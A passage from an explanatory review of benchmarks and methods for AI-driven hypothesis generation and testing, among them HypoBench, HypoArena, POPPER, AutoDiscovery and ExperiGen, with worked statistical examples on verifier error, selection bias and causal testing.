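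Hypotheses with a higher HDR can also predict less accurately. HypoBench includes one task adapted from DiscoveryBench, predicting hours of sunlight at a place in the sea. GPT-4o mini's hypotheses from a single prompt had a higher HDR (0.625) than those from the refinement loop (0.5), but about twice the prediction error. Liu and colleagues consider HDR the less reliable measure for that task.

### What makes a rule hard to find

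HypoGeniC did well when the rule used one feature and the data had no noise. DeepSeek had an HDR of 93.8% and GPT-4o mini 75.0%. Rules of depth 2 were no harder. Qwen's score rose from 81.3% to 93.8% and Llama's from 87.5% to 100%. All of these figures are multiples of 6.25, up to rounding, as they would be if each were an average of four ratings in steps of 0.25. If so, a single rating could account for some of the differences between models on easy rules.

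The drop for deeper rules is much larger. On the most complex trees, the best model, DeepSeek, reached only 38.8%. This figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, comes from the tasks that list their features openly, so the difficulty was in combining several conditions rather than inferring unstated features.

Liu and colleagues also added noise by flipping up to 30% of the labels, or added up to ten features that had no effect on the outcome. With noise, DeepSeek's rate fell to 40.0% and GPT-4o mini's to 36.2%. With irrelevant features, DeepSeek's fell to 38.3% and GPT-4o mini's to 41.7%. GPT-4o mini started lower, so it lost less. They suggest that DeepSeek's longer reasoning is sensitive to noise, but the experiment doesn't separate that from other differences between the models.

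All four models scored lower when the phrases were inside templates than when the program listed them. This is the most direct evidence in HypoBench that finding features in text makes the task harder.

### When the rule contradicts the model prior

Language models already associate good grades with college admission. Without seeing any data, the models recovered more than half of the true hypotheses about admission and shoe sales at the easiest level, but less than 20% of those about voting and personality. The team attributes the gap to how well each rule fits the models' priors. The open lists of features probably contribute, because a model can guess a hypothesis about each feature without penalty.

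The same pattern appeared once the models had data. With HypoGeniC, several models found every easy rule about admission and shoes, but the best scores on easy rules were 66.7% for voting and 48.3% for personality.

To test the effect of the model's prior more directly, Liu and colleagues inverted the admission rules, so that students are admitted with an F in maths instead of an A. The rest of the task stayed the same, so a method that relied only on the data would do equally well on both versions.

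With simple rules, all the models except GPT-4o mini still found the inverted rule. With more features or deeper trees, the four models' average fell below 15%. Qwen's score fell to 0% when there were many irrelevant features. DeepSeek did best on the harder inverted rules, which may mean longer reasoning helps when the prior is wrong.

The models can therefore follow evidence that contradicts their prior expectations when it is plain, but they revert to those expectations when the evidence is complicated. This matters for real research, where surprising findings are often the most valuable and the evidence for them is rarely plain. It also means a correct hypothesis on a familiar subject is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the data.

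### Can GPT-4o judge the match?

Two people independently judged 100 pairs of true and generated hypotheses without seeing GPT-4o's scores. Kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Judgment | Two people | GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same feature? (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Is the relationship right? (weighted kappa) | 0.86 | 0.64 |
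| Relationship ratings at most one step apart | 97.1% | 78.1% |

GPT-4o is nearly as reliable as a person at matching features. It is clearly worse at rating relationships, and more than a fifth of its ratings differed from the human rating by at least two steps on a five-step scale. Because the models find almost all the features, the final score depends mostly on the relationship ratings. Averages over many datasets are probably reliable, but small differences between methods or models are not.

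### Newer models, and a penalty for wrong hypotheses

The four models date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025. The newest model Liu and colleagues tested was OpenAI's o3, from 2025, which they ran on 11 artificial datasets. They gave it all the training data at once and asked for exactly 20 hypotheses. It found 99% of the features, but its average HDR was only 0.52. On admission rules, it scored 1.00 at depth 2, 0.45 at depth 3 and 0.25 at depth 4, so better reasoning alone did not solve the problem of combined conditions.

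*Searching for What Matters* (2026), from October, introduced a benchmark that also penalises wrong hypotheses. Its 15 tasks are artificial tables with 53 to 65 columns and at least a million rows, containing 351 planted effects in total. The model receives only the table and the name of the outcome.

Because the tables come from a simulation, the evaluator can test any claim by changing the simulation. For example, a method might claim that going more than 47 days without a purchase makes a customer six percentage points more likely to leave. The evaluator runs the simulation with more than 47 days and with fewer, then measures the difference. To pass, the claimed effect must be within 10% of the true one. Precision is the share of a method's claims that pass, including correct claims about effects that nobody planted. Recall is the share of the planted effects that the method found.

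All the methods that used a language model ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model. When asked directly, without code, the model had a precision of 0.18 and a recall of 0.33, so more than four in five of its claims were wrong. As a coding agent, it had a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.39. The researchers' own method, HypAgent, reached 0.47 and 0.51. After each discovery, HypAgent subtracts the part of the outcome that the discovery explains, so that it searches for something else next.

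HypAgent missed 172 of the planted effects. In 119 of these cases, it identified a relevant column but got the form of the relationship wrong (87 cases) or the size wrong (32 cases). HypoBench found the same weakness with older models and a looser score, so neither benchmark's scoring is likely to have caused it.

Sometimes several hypotheses fit the data equally well, like the two rules for lists of numbers in the earlier example. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models find all of them, using puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. As the number of valid answers grew, the models often still gave valid ones, but they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the total.

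The strongest current models are well ahead of the rest on at least one discovery test. In *Unsatz* (November 2026), agents tried to solve 80 test worlds from 20 scientific domains. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while no other agent solved more than 24. The task differs from HypoBench, but the size of the gap suggests that scores from 2024 models are a poor guide to what the best models could now do. Neither leader appears to have a published HypoBench score.

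### Literature plus data on the real tasks

Nobody knows the true rules behind HypoBench's seven real tasks, so for these the benchmark measures prediction on data from a different source. Six come from the HypoGeniC and *Literature Meets Data* experiments. In the seventh, which is new, a model reads a paper's abstract and predicts whether the paper was among the most cited or least cited 10% of its journal's papers two years after publication.

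The table averages the results for the four models. Novelty and plausibility are GPT-4o's ratings of the hypotheses, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Novelty | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or hypotheses | 62.9 | | |
| Few-shot prompting | 68.5 | | |
| Hypotheses written without data | 62.9 | 2.35 | 4.08 |
| Hypotheses from papers only | 61.4 | 2.07 | 4.17 |
| Hypotheses from one prompt of examples | 67.6 | 2.55 | 3.84 |
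| Refinement loop | 67.5 | 2.80 | 3.75 |
| HypoGeniC | 72.8 | 2.53 | 3.94 |
| Papers and data combined | 76.1 | 2.48 | 4.12 |

In HypoBench, combining papers with data was the most accurate method for all four models. It beat HypoGeniC by 3.3 points on average, although the gain was about 4 to 5 points for three of the models and only 0.2 for Qwen. In the 2024 experiments, however, HypoRefine scored 3.1 points below HypoGeniC on average. HypoRefine appears to be the same method as the one in HypoBench, so the benefit of adding papers depends heavily on the choice of tasks and models.

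The paper states that all the data-driven methods beat few-shot prompting, but its results don't support this. In the earlier scores for each model, few-shot prompting did better than the single prompt and the refinement loop for both Llama and DeepSeek, and about as well as HypoGeniC for Llama. Averaged over the four models, the single prompt and the refinement loop also did slightly worse than few-shot prompting.

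The text also states that hypotheses from papers alone, and those written without data, beat asking the model with no hypotheses. Averaged over the models, however, the papers-only hypotheses scored 1.5 points lower than using no hypotheses, and those written without data scored the same. These differences are within the standard errors, so neither kind appears to have helped.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on many more examples. It reached 77.3% on the new sources, close to the combined method. On data from the original source, it reached 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for the best hypotheses. Some of that 8.7-point gap may come from real patterns the hypotheses missed, and some from quirks of the original source that no good hypothesis should include.

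As in the 2024 experiments, hypotheses didn't always transfer well between models. GPT-4o mini scored 75.3% with its own hypotheses and between 64.7% and 66.1% with those of the other three models.

### Ratings of novelty and plausibility

The ratings in the table show that plausibility is a poor substitute for testing. GPT-4o gave its highest plausibility ratings to the hypotheses generated from papers alone, which predicted worst. The hypotheses from the refinement loop were rated the most novel and least plausible, and they predicted no better than few-shot prompting.

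Liu and colleagues conclude that methods struggle to be both novel and plausible, but the rating instructions partly guarantee this result. The top plausibility score is for hypotheses "fully aligning with established knowledge", and the lowest novelty score is for ideas that are already widely known. A restatement of a published finding will therefore be rated as highly plausible and not at all novel. GPT-4o also receives a list of existing findings to compare the hypotheses with, so those that a model derived from the literature are bound to look familiar.

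No one checked these ratings against human judgment, and the team calls them preliminary. GPT-4's ratings in the 2023 MOOSE study had already proved unreliable. Ratings like these can help sort a long list of hypotheses, but they aren't evidence that any of them is true.

### HypoArena: hypotheses from incomplete evidence

An investigator often has to form hypotheses before there is a clean dataset with a recorded outcome. After a server failure, for example, there may be only fragmentary logs, which could point to a memory leak or to two services waiting for each other. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, published a benchmark for this stage in July 2026, called HypoArena. (They are not the Zhong and colleagues who built the 2022 and 2023 systems.)

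HypoArena has 988 cases from six fields. Of these, 625 come from research papers in biomedicine, machine learning and social science. The other 363 come from company filings with analysts' reports, engineers' accounts of computer failures, and US government accident investigations.

Such documents state their conclusions, so the team had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one as it might have looked before anyone reached a conclusion. For an accident, the rewritten version includes the timeline, instrument readings and ignored warnings, but not the official cause. GPT-5.4 also extracted the document's own hypotheses, which the team calls the reference. An auditing agent checked whether the text revealed the answer and whether the evidence supported the reference, and sent back any case that failed for revision. Specialists checked 60 finished cases, and 92% met every criterion, but only 80% of the biomedical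 cases did.

The tested model reads the rewritten document. For research cases, it writes one hypothesis and a plan to test it, and for other cases it writes several hypotheses with evidence. Another model, Seed-2.0-pro, compares two models' answers to the same case. It considers whether the hypotheses fit the facts, go beyond them and have good support. When there are several hypotheses, it also considers whether they are distinct and useful and cover a broad range. It judges each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time.

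A statistical model converts these comparisons into ratings, much as chess ratings come from games. In its standard form, each competitor has a strength π, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + θ√(π_A π_B))

The θ term allows for ties. If A's strength is 2, B's is 1 and θ is 0.5, A wins 54% of the time, B wins 27%, and they tie 19%.

Fifteen models took part, and the reference entered anonymously as a sixteenth competitor. Ratings start at 1,500.

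| Rank | Competitor | Rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,654 | 71.3% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,653 | 71.4% |
| 3 | GPT-5.4 | 1,631 | 70.7% |
| 4 | The reference | 1,591 | 57.8% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.6 | 1,583 | 58.2% |
| 14 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,394 | 20.7% |
| 16 | Kimi K2.5 | 1,290 | 9.2% |

Three models therefore ranked above the experts' own hypotheses, at least as GPT-5.4 had extracted them. These reference hypotheses ranked second on accident investigations, their best result, and ninth in social science, their worst.

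This does not show that the models' hypotheses are more often correct. The judge isn't told what the investigators found and doesn't treat the reference as the right answer. The team chose this design because several hypotheses can be reasonable before the facts are known, and comparing each answer with the reference would penalise good alternatives. But a wrong cause can then beat the right one if it is argued better. For the accident cases, the researchers could also have counted how often a model's list included the official cause, which would have been closer to a test of correctness.

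The ranking is fairly stable as a measure of how good hypotheses look. Specialists made 1,500 comparisons in three fields, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the judge's, where 1 is identical order. The correlation was 0.97 in finance, 0.85 in social science and 0.53 in biomedicine. A second judging model, MiMo-v2-pro, agreed with the first judge on only 66% of individual comparisons but produced nearly the same ranking, with the same top three.

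The reference's rank is much less stable, falling from fourth to seventh under the second judge. The team also had Seed-2.0-pro score each answer separately from 1 to 5, in a larger table that listed most models twice, with and without extra analysis tools. The reference ranked first of 31 by these scores but eighth in the pairwise comparisons. In the research fields, at least 95% of the separate scores were 4 or higher, so they barely distinguish good answers from average ones. This is another reason to be cautious about the 1-to-5 ratings in HypoBench.

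Conference acceptance decisions give the judge some outside support. The machine learning cases come from papers submitted to a 2026 conference, and the reference had a rating of 1,578 on accepted papers and 1,530 on rejected ones. Acceptance depends on much more than the hypothesis, so even a perfect judge might find only a modest difference.

The extra tools were 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, such as listing competing hypotheses and looking for evidence against each. They raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. In some of the records the team read, a model worked out several plausible explanations during its analysis but left most of them out of its final answer.

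## 2025 onwards: statistical tests, confounders and new experiments

A hypothesis can predict outcomes well on held-out data and still mislead. It may rank first partly by luck, the feature it names may stand in for something else (a confounder), or the verifier that judged the texts may have made mistakes that look like a pattern. More held-out data reduce the luck but not the other two problems, and can make a false finding look more certain.

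### When the verifier makes mistakes

Two numbers describe a verifier's errors. Sensitivity is the share of texts with a feature that the verifier marks as having it, and specificity is the share of texts without the feature that it marks as lacking it. If a share p of the texts truly has the feature, the verifier reports

measured share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

In the invented airline example, 30% of the reviews of airline A and 14% of those of airline B complained about legroom, a true difference of 0.16. Suppose the verifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for both airlines. Then it reports

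A: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.340
B: 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.86 = 0.212

The measured difference is 0.128. Errors that are equally common in both groups multiply the true difference by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.8 here, so they can shrink a real difference but can't create one. With 200 reviews per airline, the measured difference has a p-value of about 1 in 260, which is too high to pass the threshold for 60 candidates. The true difference would pass.

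Errors that differ between the groups are more dangerous. Suppose 14% of each airline's reviews complain about legroom. But airline A sells seat upgrades, so its customers write more about seats, and the verifier's specificity for A is only 80%. The measured rates are then 0.298 for A and 0.212 for B, a false difference of 0.086. With 200 reviews per airline, the p-value is about 0.05, and with 2,000 the false difference is six standard errors from zero.

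A researcher can correct for this by hand-labeling a sample from each group and estimating the verifier's error rates separately. For airline A, the corrected share is (0.298 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.14, which is the true figure. A single pooled sample would hide the difference between the groups' error rates.

Current verifiers are often less than 90% accurate. Sengupta and colleagues had three specialists label 1,000 tweets and Reddit comments for features such as metaphor and politically charged language. Against the majority label, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.80, GPT-4o 0.79 and Qwen3-32B 0.76. The specialists' agreement with one another was only 0.69 (kappa), so part of the shortfall reflects features that are hard for anyone to judge. If half the texts had a feature and both kinds of error were equally common, an F1 of 0.80 would mean 80% sensitivity and specificity, and the verifier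 would measure a true difference of 0.16 as 0.096.

Sengupta and colleagues also flipped some of the verifier's labels at random. The number of significant hypotheses about headlines fell from 18 to 15 with 10% of labels flipped, and to 12 with 20% flipped. For fake reviews, it fell from 16 to 13 and then to 10. Random errors like these are less harmful because they tend to lose true hypotheses rather than add false ones. The researchers didn't test errors that are more common in one group than in the other.

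### Lucky winners and remembered data

Luck can inflate the estimates for true hypotheses as well as false ones. Suppose a researcher tests 20 hypotheses on held-out data, each with a true validity of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.04. All 20 are correct, but the highest estimate will be about 0.175 on average. If the researcher plans a follow-up study to detect an effect of that size, they will recruit about a third of the people needed to detect the true effect.

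Dell and Rambachan state the problem formally. The estimated validities of the J hypotheses are roughly normal around the true ones:

(V̂(h₁), …, V̂(h_J)) ~ N(V, Σ)

Here Σ describes how uncertain the estimates are and how much they vary together. Each estimate is unbiased by itself, but reporting the largest one introduces bias, even though none of the hypotheses came from the held-out data. Dell and Rambachan recommend statistical corrections for this bias. Selecting the largest estimates may also explain part of the gap between the model's and the crowd workers' figures for the 13 discoveries of D5.

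Testing hypotheses on fresh data also leaves fewer texts for generating them. Analysts who train ordinary predictors often avoid this loss with cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set. Dell and Rambachan regard cross-validation for hypothesis generation as an unsolved problem, because each round would produce a different list of hypotheses.

Leakage from a model's training data is harder to detect. The Upworthy headline experiments and several analyses of them are public. A model may propose that surprise attracts clicks because its training text included an analysis that found this in the same experiments. If a researcher tests the idea on held-out Upworthy headlines, the p-value will be too small because those headlines helped suggest the hypothesis. The safest check is to test the hypothesis on texts written after the model's training data ended, or in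 a new experiment.

### POPPER: a sequence of attempted refutations

A researcher who tests a false hypothesis in five independent ways and stops at the first p-value below 0.10 has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of a false positive. An automated agent can run many more tests than a person, so it needs a rule that lets it stop at any point without raising the error rate.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by trying to refute claims. Given a hypothesis such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", an immune signalling protein, a design agent proposes a measurable result that should follow if the hypothesis is true. Another model checks that the proposed test is relevant, and an execution agent writes and runs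 the code and reports a p-value. The design agent sees the names of the tables and columns but not the data, so it can't pick tests based on which numbers look promising.

POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis that the gene has no effect. A failed test therefore lowers the evidence for the user's hypothesis but never refutes it.

POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

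An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the average payout is at most a dollar. POPPER reinvests the payout from each test in the next, so it multiplies the e-values. A bet with an average payout of at most one dollar can pay ten dollars or more at most one time in ten. POPPER therefore accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 for an error rate of α = 0.1. The error rate stays at or below α however many tests POPPER runs and whenever it stops.

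In the published ZAP70 example, the first test had a p-value of 1.0 and an e-value of 0.5, which implies κ = ½. The second test found that ZAP70's activity across tissues correlated with that of related genes (p = 0.0088). Its e-value was 5.33, which raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third test produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, had a p-value of 0.00047 and an e-value of about 23. The reported final product is 30.78, half of 2.67 × 23, apparently because the third test was given an e-value of 0.5. The product is above 10 with or without that factor.

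Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published findings from DiscoveryBench and on two sets of gene hypotheses, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. The target error rate was 0.10.

| Method | False hypotheses accepted: DiscoveryBench, gene set 1, gene set 2 | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 0.103, 0.082, 0.085 | 0.638, 0.580, 0.591 |
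| POPPER without the relevance check | 0.134, 0.340, 0.300 | 0.610, 0.897, 0.717 |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 0.311, 0.264, 0.173 | 0.741, 0.800, 0.650 |
| One agent alternating between reasoning and code | 0.078, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.383, 0.010, 0.020 |

POPPER stayed close to its target and found far more true hypotheses than the single agent. Its result of 0.103 was slightly above the target, but Huang and colleagues count a method as controlled if the target is within one standard deviation of its result. Fisher's method accepted more true hypotheses than POPPER, but also about two to three times as many false ones.

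The guarantee depends on the agents performing their tasks correctly, and some models performed them badly. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 23% of the false hypotheses from DiscoveryBench and 78% of those in the first gene set. With OpenAI's o1, the figures were 9% and 3%. Huang and colleagues found that misinterpreted p-values were the largest category of POPPER's failures, at 36%.

The mathematics also requires each test to look for something that can't be there if the null hypothesis is true, which in this example is that ZAP70 doesn't regulate interleukin-2. Two genes can be active in the same tissues simply because immune cells use both, so the second ZAP70 test doesn't clearly meet this condition. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and judged that 77% followed strongly from the hypothesis, while the model that checked relevance passed 85%. Shuffling the columns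 removes the relationships between them, including those that confounders cause, so the error rates measure how often chance or faulty code misleads POPPER, but not how often confounders do.

Nine computational biologists did the same work on the first gene set. Their error rate and their share of true hypotheses accepted were similar to POPPER's, though nine people are too few to detect a modest difference. POPPER was 9.7 times faster. It limits the error rate for each hypothesis separately, so a researcher who runs it on 60 false hypotheses should expect up to six to pass. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to later work.

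### Searching for surprises

POPPER has to be given a hypothesis. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a language model a dataset without a research question and has it search for results that contradict its predictions.

Before each experiment, the program asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. After the model has written and run an analysis, the program shows it the results and asks 30 more times. It represents the answers as beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a probability:

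before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + 30 − k)
after: Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + (30 − k) + (30 − m))

Here k and m are the numbers of "true" answers before and after. Agarwal and colleagues measure Bayesian surprise, the distance between the two distributions, by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It counts only if the average crosses 0.5.

The program records a surprise against a firm expectation only if nearly all of the model's answers change. Suppose the model answers "true" 27 times out of 30 beforehand, for an average of 28/32, or 0.875. If it answers "true" only twice out of 30 after seeing the results, the new average is 30/62, or 0.48, and the program records a surprise. With five "true" answers, the average would be 33/62, or 0.53, and the result wouldn't count.

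The program combines the model's prior belief with the evidence because the model doesn't do this well by itself. In one test, GPT-4o gave an average of 0.96 for the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. After Agarwal and colleagues showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its average fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior belief, whereas the explicit calculation gave 0.74.

The hypotheses form a tree, in which each new one builds on the experiments above it. Like HypoGeniC, the program uses an upper confidence bound to choose where to continue, but it scores each branch by its share of surprises instead of accuracy. On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than the alternatives and did best on 17 of the datasets.

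People with master's degrees or PhDs in science and engineering then rated 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. They found 67% of the results from this method surprising, compared with 11% when the program instead rewarded results that the model directly called surprising and 15% when it rewarded results the model called interesting. The raters' scores for how interesting the results were barely differed between the methods (0.73 to 0.76), so asking whether a finding is interesting evidently tells researchers little.

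Rewarding surprise is risky because errors are surprising too. If 300 of the 500 hypotheses are false, about 15 will reach p < 0.05 by chance. The ones the model rightly doubted will look like discoveries, and the search will then explore around them. The paper's main text describes no correction for testing so many hypotheses. More of the surprises came when the model expected a relationship and the data didn't show it. These can also be errors, since a small dataset often fails to show a real relationship. Faulty analysis seems to be a smaller problem. Two annotators examined 175 experiments on one dataset and judged that the code followed the plan in 98% of them.

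### A generator and an experimenter

POPPER and AutoDiscovery work on tables with predefined columns, whereas ExperiGen, by Sengupta and colleagues, starts from raw texts or images. A generator agent proposes a hypothesis after reading a summary of the data, five random examples and the hypotheses it has already accepted. An experimenter agent decides which features and background variables it needs, has a language model label the texts for them, and writes code for the statistical test. The generator then uses the p-value and effect size to revise the hypothesis or request a further check.

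ExperiGen divides the significance threshold by the number of steps allowed for each starting idea, so with four steps a hypothesis needs a p-value below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. This doesn't correct for the number of starting ideas, so if 30 were all false, one or two could still pass. The usual justification for dividing the threshold also assumes that the researcher chose the tests beforehand, but the generator chooses each test after seeing the last result on the same data. The held-out data therefore provide the main protection against false positives. In a regression on held-out data, 157 of ExperiGen's hypotheses across ten tasks were significant, compared with 76 for HypotheSAEs and 37 for HypoGeniC.

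ExperiGen rejected one of its hypotheses after repeated testing. Like HypotheSAEs, it first linked the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" to Republican speeches (p < 0.001). In follow-up tests, it found that members of the majority party used this procedural phrase about 3.2 times as often as other members, and about 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When the regression included majority status as well as party, the coefficient for party fell from 0.30 to 0.02. In a Congress with a Democratic majority, Democrats used the phrase more than Republicans did.

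Sengupta and colleagues use this case to argue that HypoGeniC and HypotheSAEs check hypotheses only by how well they predict. This is largely fair to HypoGeniC, since Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on new data but didn't test each finding for significance or control for other variables. But Movva and colleagues tested each HypotheSAEs hypothesis alongside the other 19 in a regression on held-out data, so the criticism is unfair to their method. Sengupta and colleagues used the same kind of test to count their own successes.

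A regression with 19 other hypotheses can't remove a confounder that none of them covers, so the criticism is right about this phrase. But Movva and colleagues' speeches came from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers, so no test on those data could have separated party from majority status. Sengupta and colleagues needed speeches from another period to do that. The covariate method of Xu and colleagues also handles such confounders, but the researcher has to think of them, whereas in ExperiGen a model can suggest them.

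Another case concerns a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and reward anyone who changes it. ExperiGen found that early replies succeed more often. The first reply changed the poster's mind 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for later ones. The effect remained after the experimenter controlled for 12 measures of the reply's quality and excluded replies sent after the poster had probably stopped reading the thread. HypoGeniC and HypotheSAEs couldn't have found this, because it depends on when people replied, not what they wrote.

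But one of the two conclusions that ExperiGen stored from this analysis is that replies work best between 30 minutes and two hours after the post, although its second test had found that success falls steadily over time, with no best moment. The experimenter makes mistakes in other analyses too. On 20 published hypotheses that a specialist had sorted by how hard they were to analyze correctly, the default model, Qwen3-32B, got 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. OpenAI's o3 got 90% and 70%.

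Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's, compared with 20% to 25% of the other methods'. Five professors also rated 10 hypotheses about the Reddit forum, giving 25 ratings in total. They judged the hypotheses novel in 88% of the ratings and worth pursuing in 76%. The abstract gives the second figure as 70% and incorrectly refers to 25 hypotheses.

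### When the treatment is random and the outcome is text

Researchers can control only for confounders they have thought of and measured, whereas random assignment deals with all confounders because it doesn't depend on the participants' characteristics.

*Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) applies this to trials in which the participants' own words are the outcome. Here a treatment may change what people write, whereas in the headline studies a text may cause clicks. In a drug trial, for instance, patients might describe effects that no questionnaire covered.

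Let W be 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be what a person would write with and without the treatment. Random assignment makes W independent of both, so any systematic difference between the two groups' texts is an effect of the treatment. The method has three steps, and it splits the data first:

1. **Is there any effect?** A model learns from one part of the data to guess each text's group, then guesses for the held-out texts. The researchers shuffle the group labels many times to see how well it would do by chance. If it gets 62% right and only 4 of 999 shuffles do as well, the p-value is 5/1,000.
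2. **What is the effect on?** A language model reads the first part of the data and proposes themes, each with a scale, such as how negative the text is. A person then scores the held-out texts on these scales without knowing which group they came from.
3. **How much is missing?** The researchers calculate the completeness of the themes, with the treatment as the thing to predict.

Human scoring in the second step addresses the verifier's mistakes. A scorer who doesn't know which group a text came from can't deliberately favour one group, though the text may reveal it. Human labels are expensive, so Modarressi and colleagues also show how to combine a few of them with many machine labels. To guard against hindsight, they have researchers publish the themes the algorithm proposed before opening the held-out data, rather than register the algorithm in advance. This suits language models because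 their output is hard to reproduce.

Their own demonstration used Google's Gemini to compare two groups of abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, and a team member scored the held-out ones. The themes captured almost all of the difference that the benchmark could detect. The abstracts weren't randomly assigned to groups, so this shows that the procedure can describe a difference, not that it has found a causal effect. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) addresses the same problem for images as well as text.

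### Testing hypotheses on new experiments

Headlines are convenient for causal tests because websites already assign them to readers at random in A/B tests. In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) combined language models, a trained predictor and psychology experiments to generate hypotheses from more than 60,000 headlines in over 32,000 A/B tests. They then checked some of the hypotheses on 1,600 other A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts.

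Describing physical reactions increased engagement, and focusing on the positive side of human behaviour reduced it. A third hypothesis was that mentioning multimedia, such as videos or GIFs, would affect engagement. It raised engagement in one setting and lowered it in the other. Testing only on held-out data from the original source would have confirmed the hypothesis without revealing this reversal.

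As with the Upworthy data, these tests compare whole headlines, so they can't show which words caused the clicks. Acting on a hypothesis can also change whether it is true. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* describes a Yale study in which Tong Wang, K. Sudhir and their team trained a model to form and test explanations of why headlines work. A model trained only to copy the winners tends to overuse words like "shocking", which raises clicks briefly until readers learn to distrust such headlines.

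*Literature Meets Data* also reports a randomised experiment, in which people judged reviews and stories more accurately after reading generated hypotheses. The experiment tested whether the hypotheses were useful, not what caused the outcomes.

Sengupta and colleagues ran the most direct test of a generated hypothesis, working with a large consumer brand. ExperiGen had analysed visits to the company's web pages and concluded that horizontally centred forms with a soft shadow behind them attract more sign-ups. In 312,004 past sessions, 1.08% of visitors who saw such forms signed up, compared with 0.28% for other forms. The team registered the hypothesis in advance and split the site's visitors evenly between the existing page and a new design. The new design brought in 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400, an increase of 344% (p < 10⁻⁶).

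Chance can't explain a gap that large, and random assignment rules out differences between the visitors. But it is unclear which change to the page was responsible. The company compared its existing page with a new design that had both features, so any other difference between the two pages could have contributed. To isolate the effect of the shadow, the company would have to test two pages that differ only in the shadow.

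Much of the original 3.8 in the past data may be due to the forms' position on the page rather than to centring. When ExperiGen compared forms in similar positions, 0.97% of visitors signed up with centred forms and 0.78% with off-centre ones. Both rates are far above the 0.28% for "other forms", which suggests that this group included many forms in poor positions, such as the footer. The A/B test also covered only one hypothesis, about page layout at one company, so it doesn't show how many of ExperiGen's other hypotheses would hold up in an experiment.
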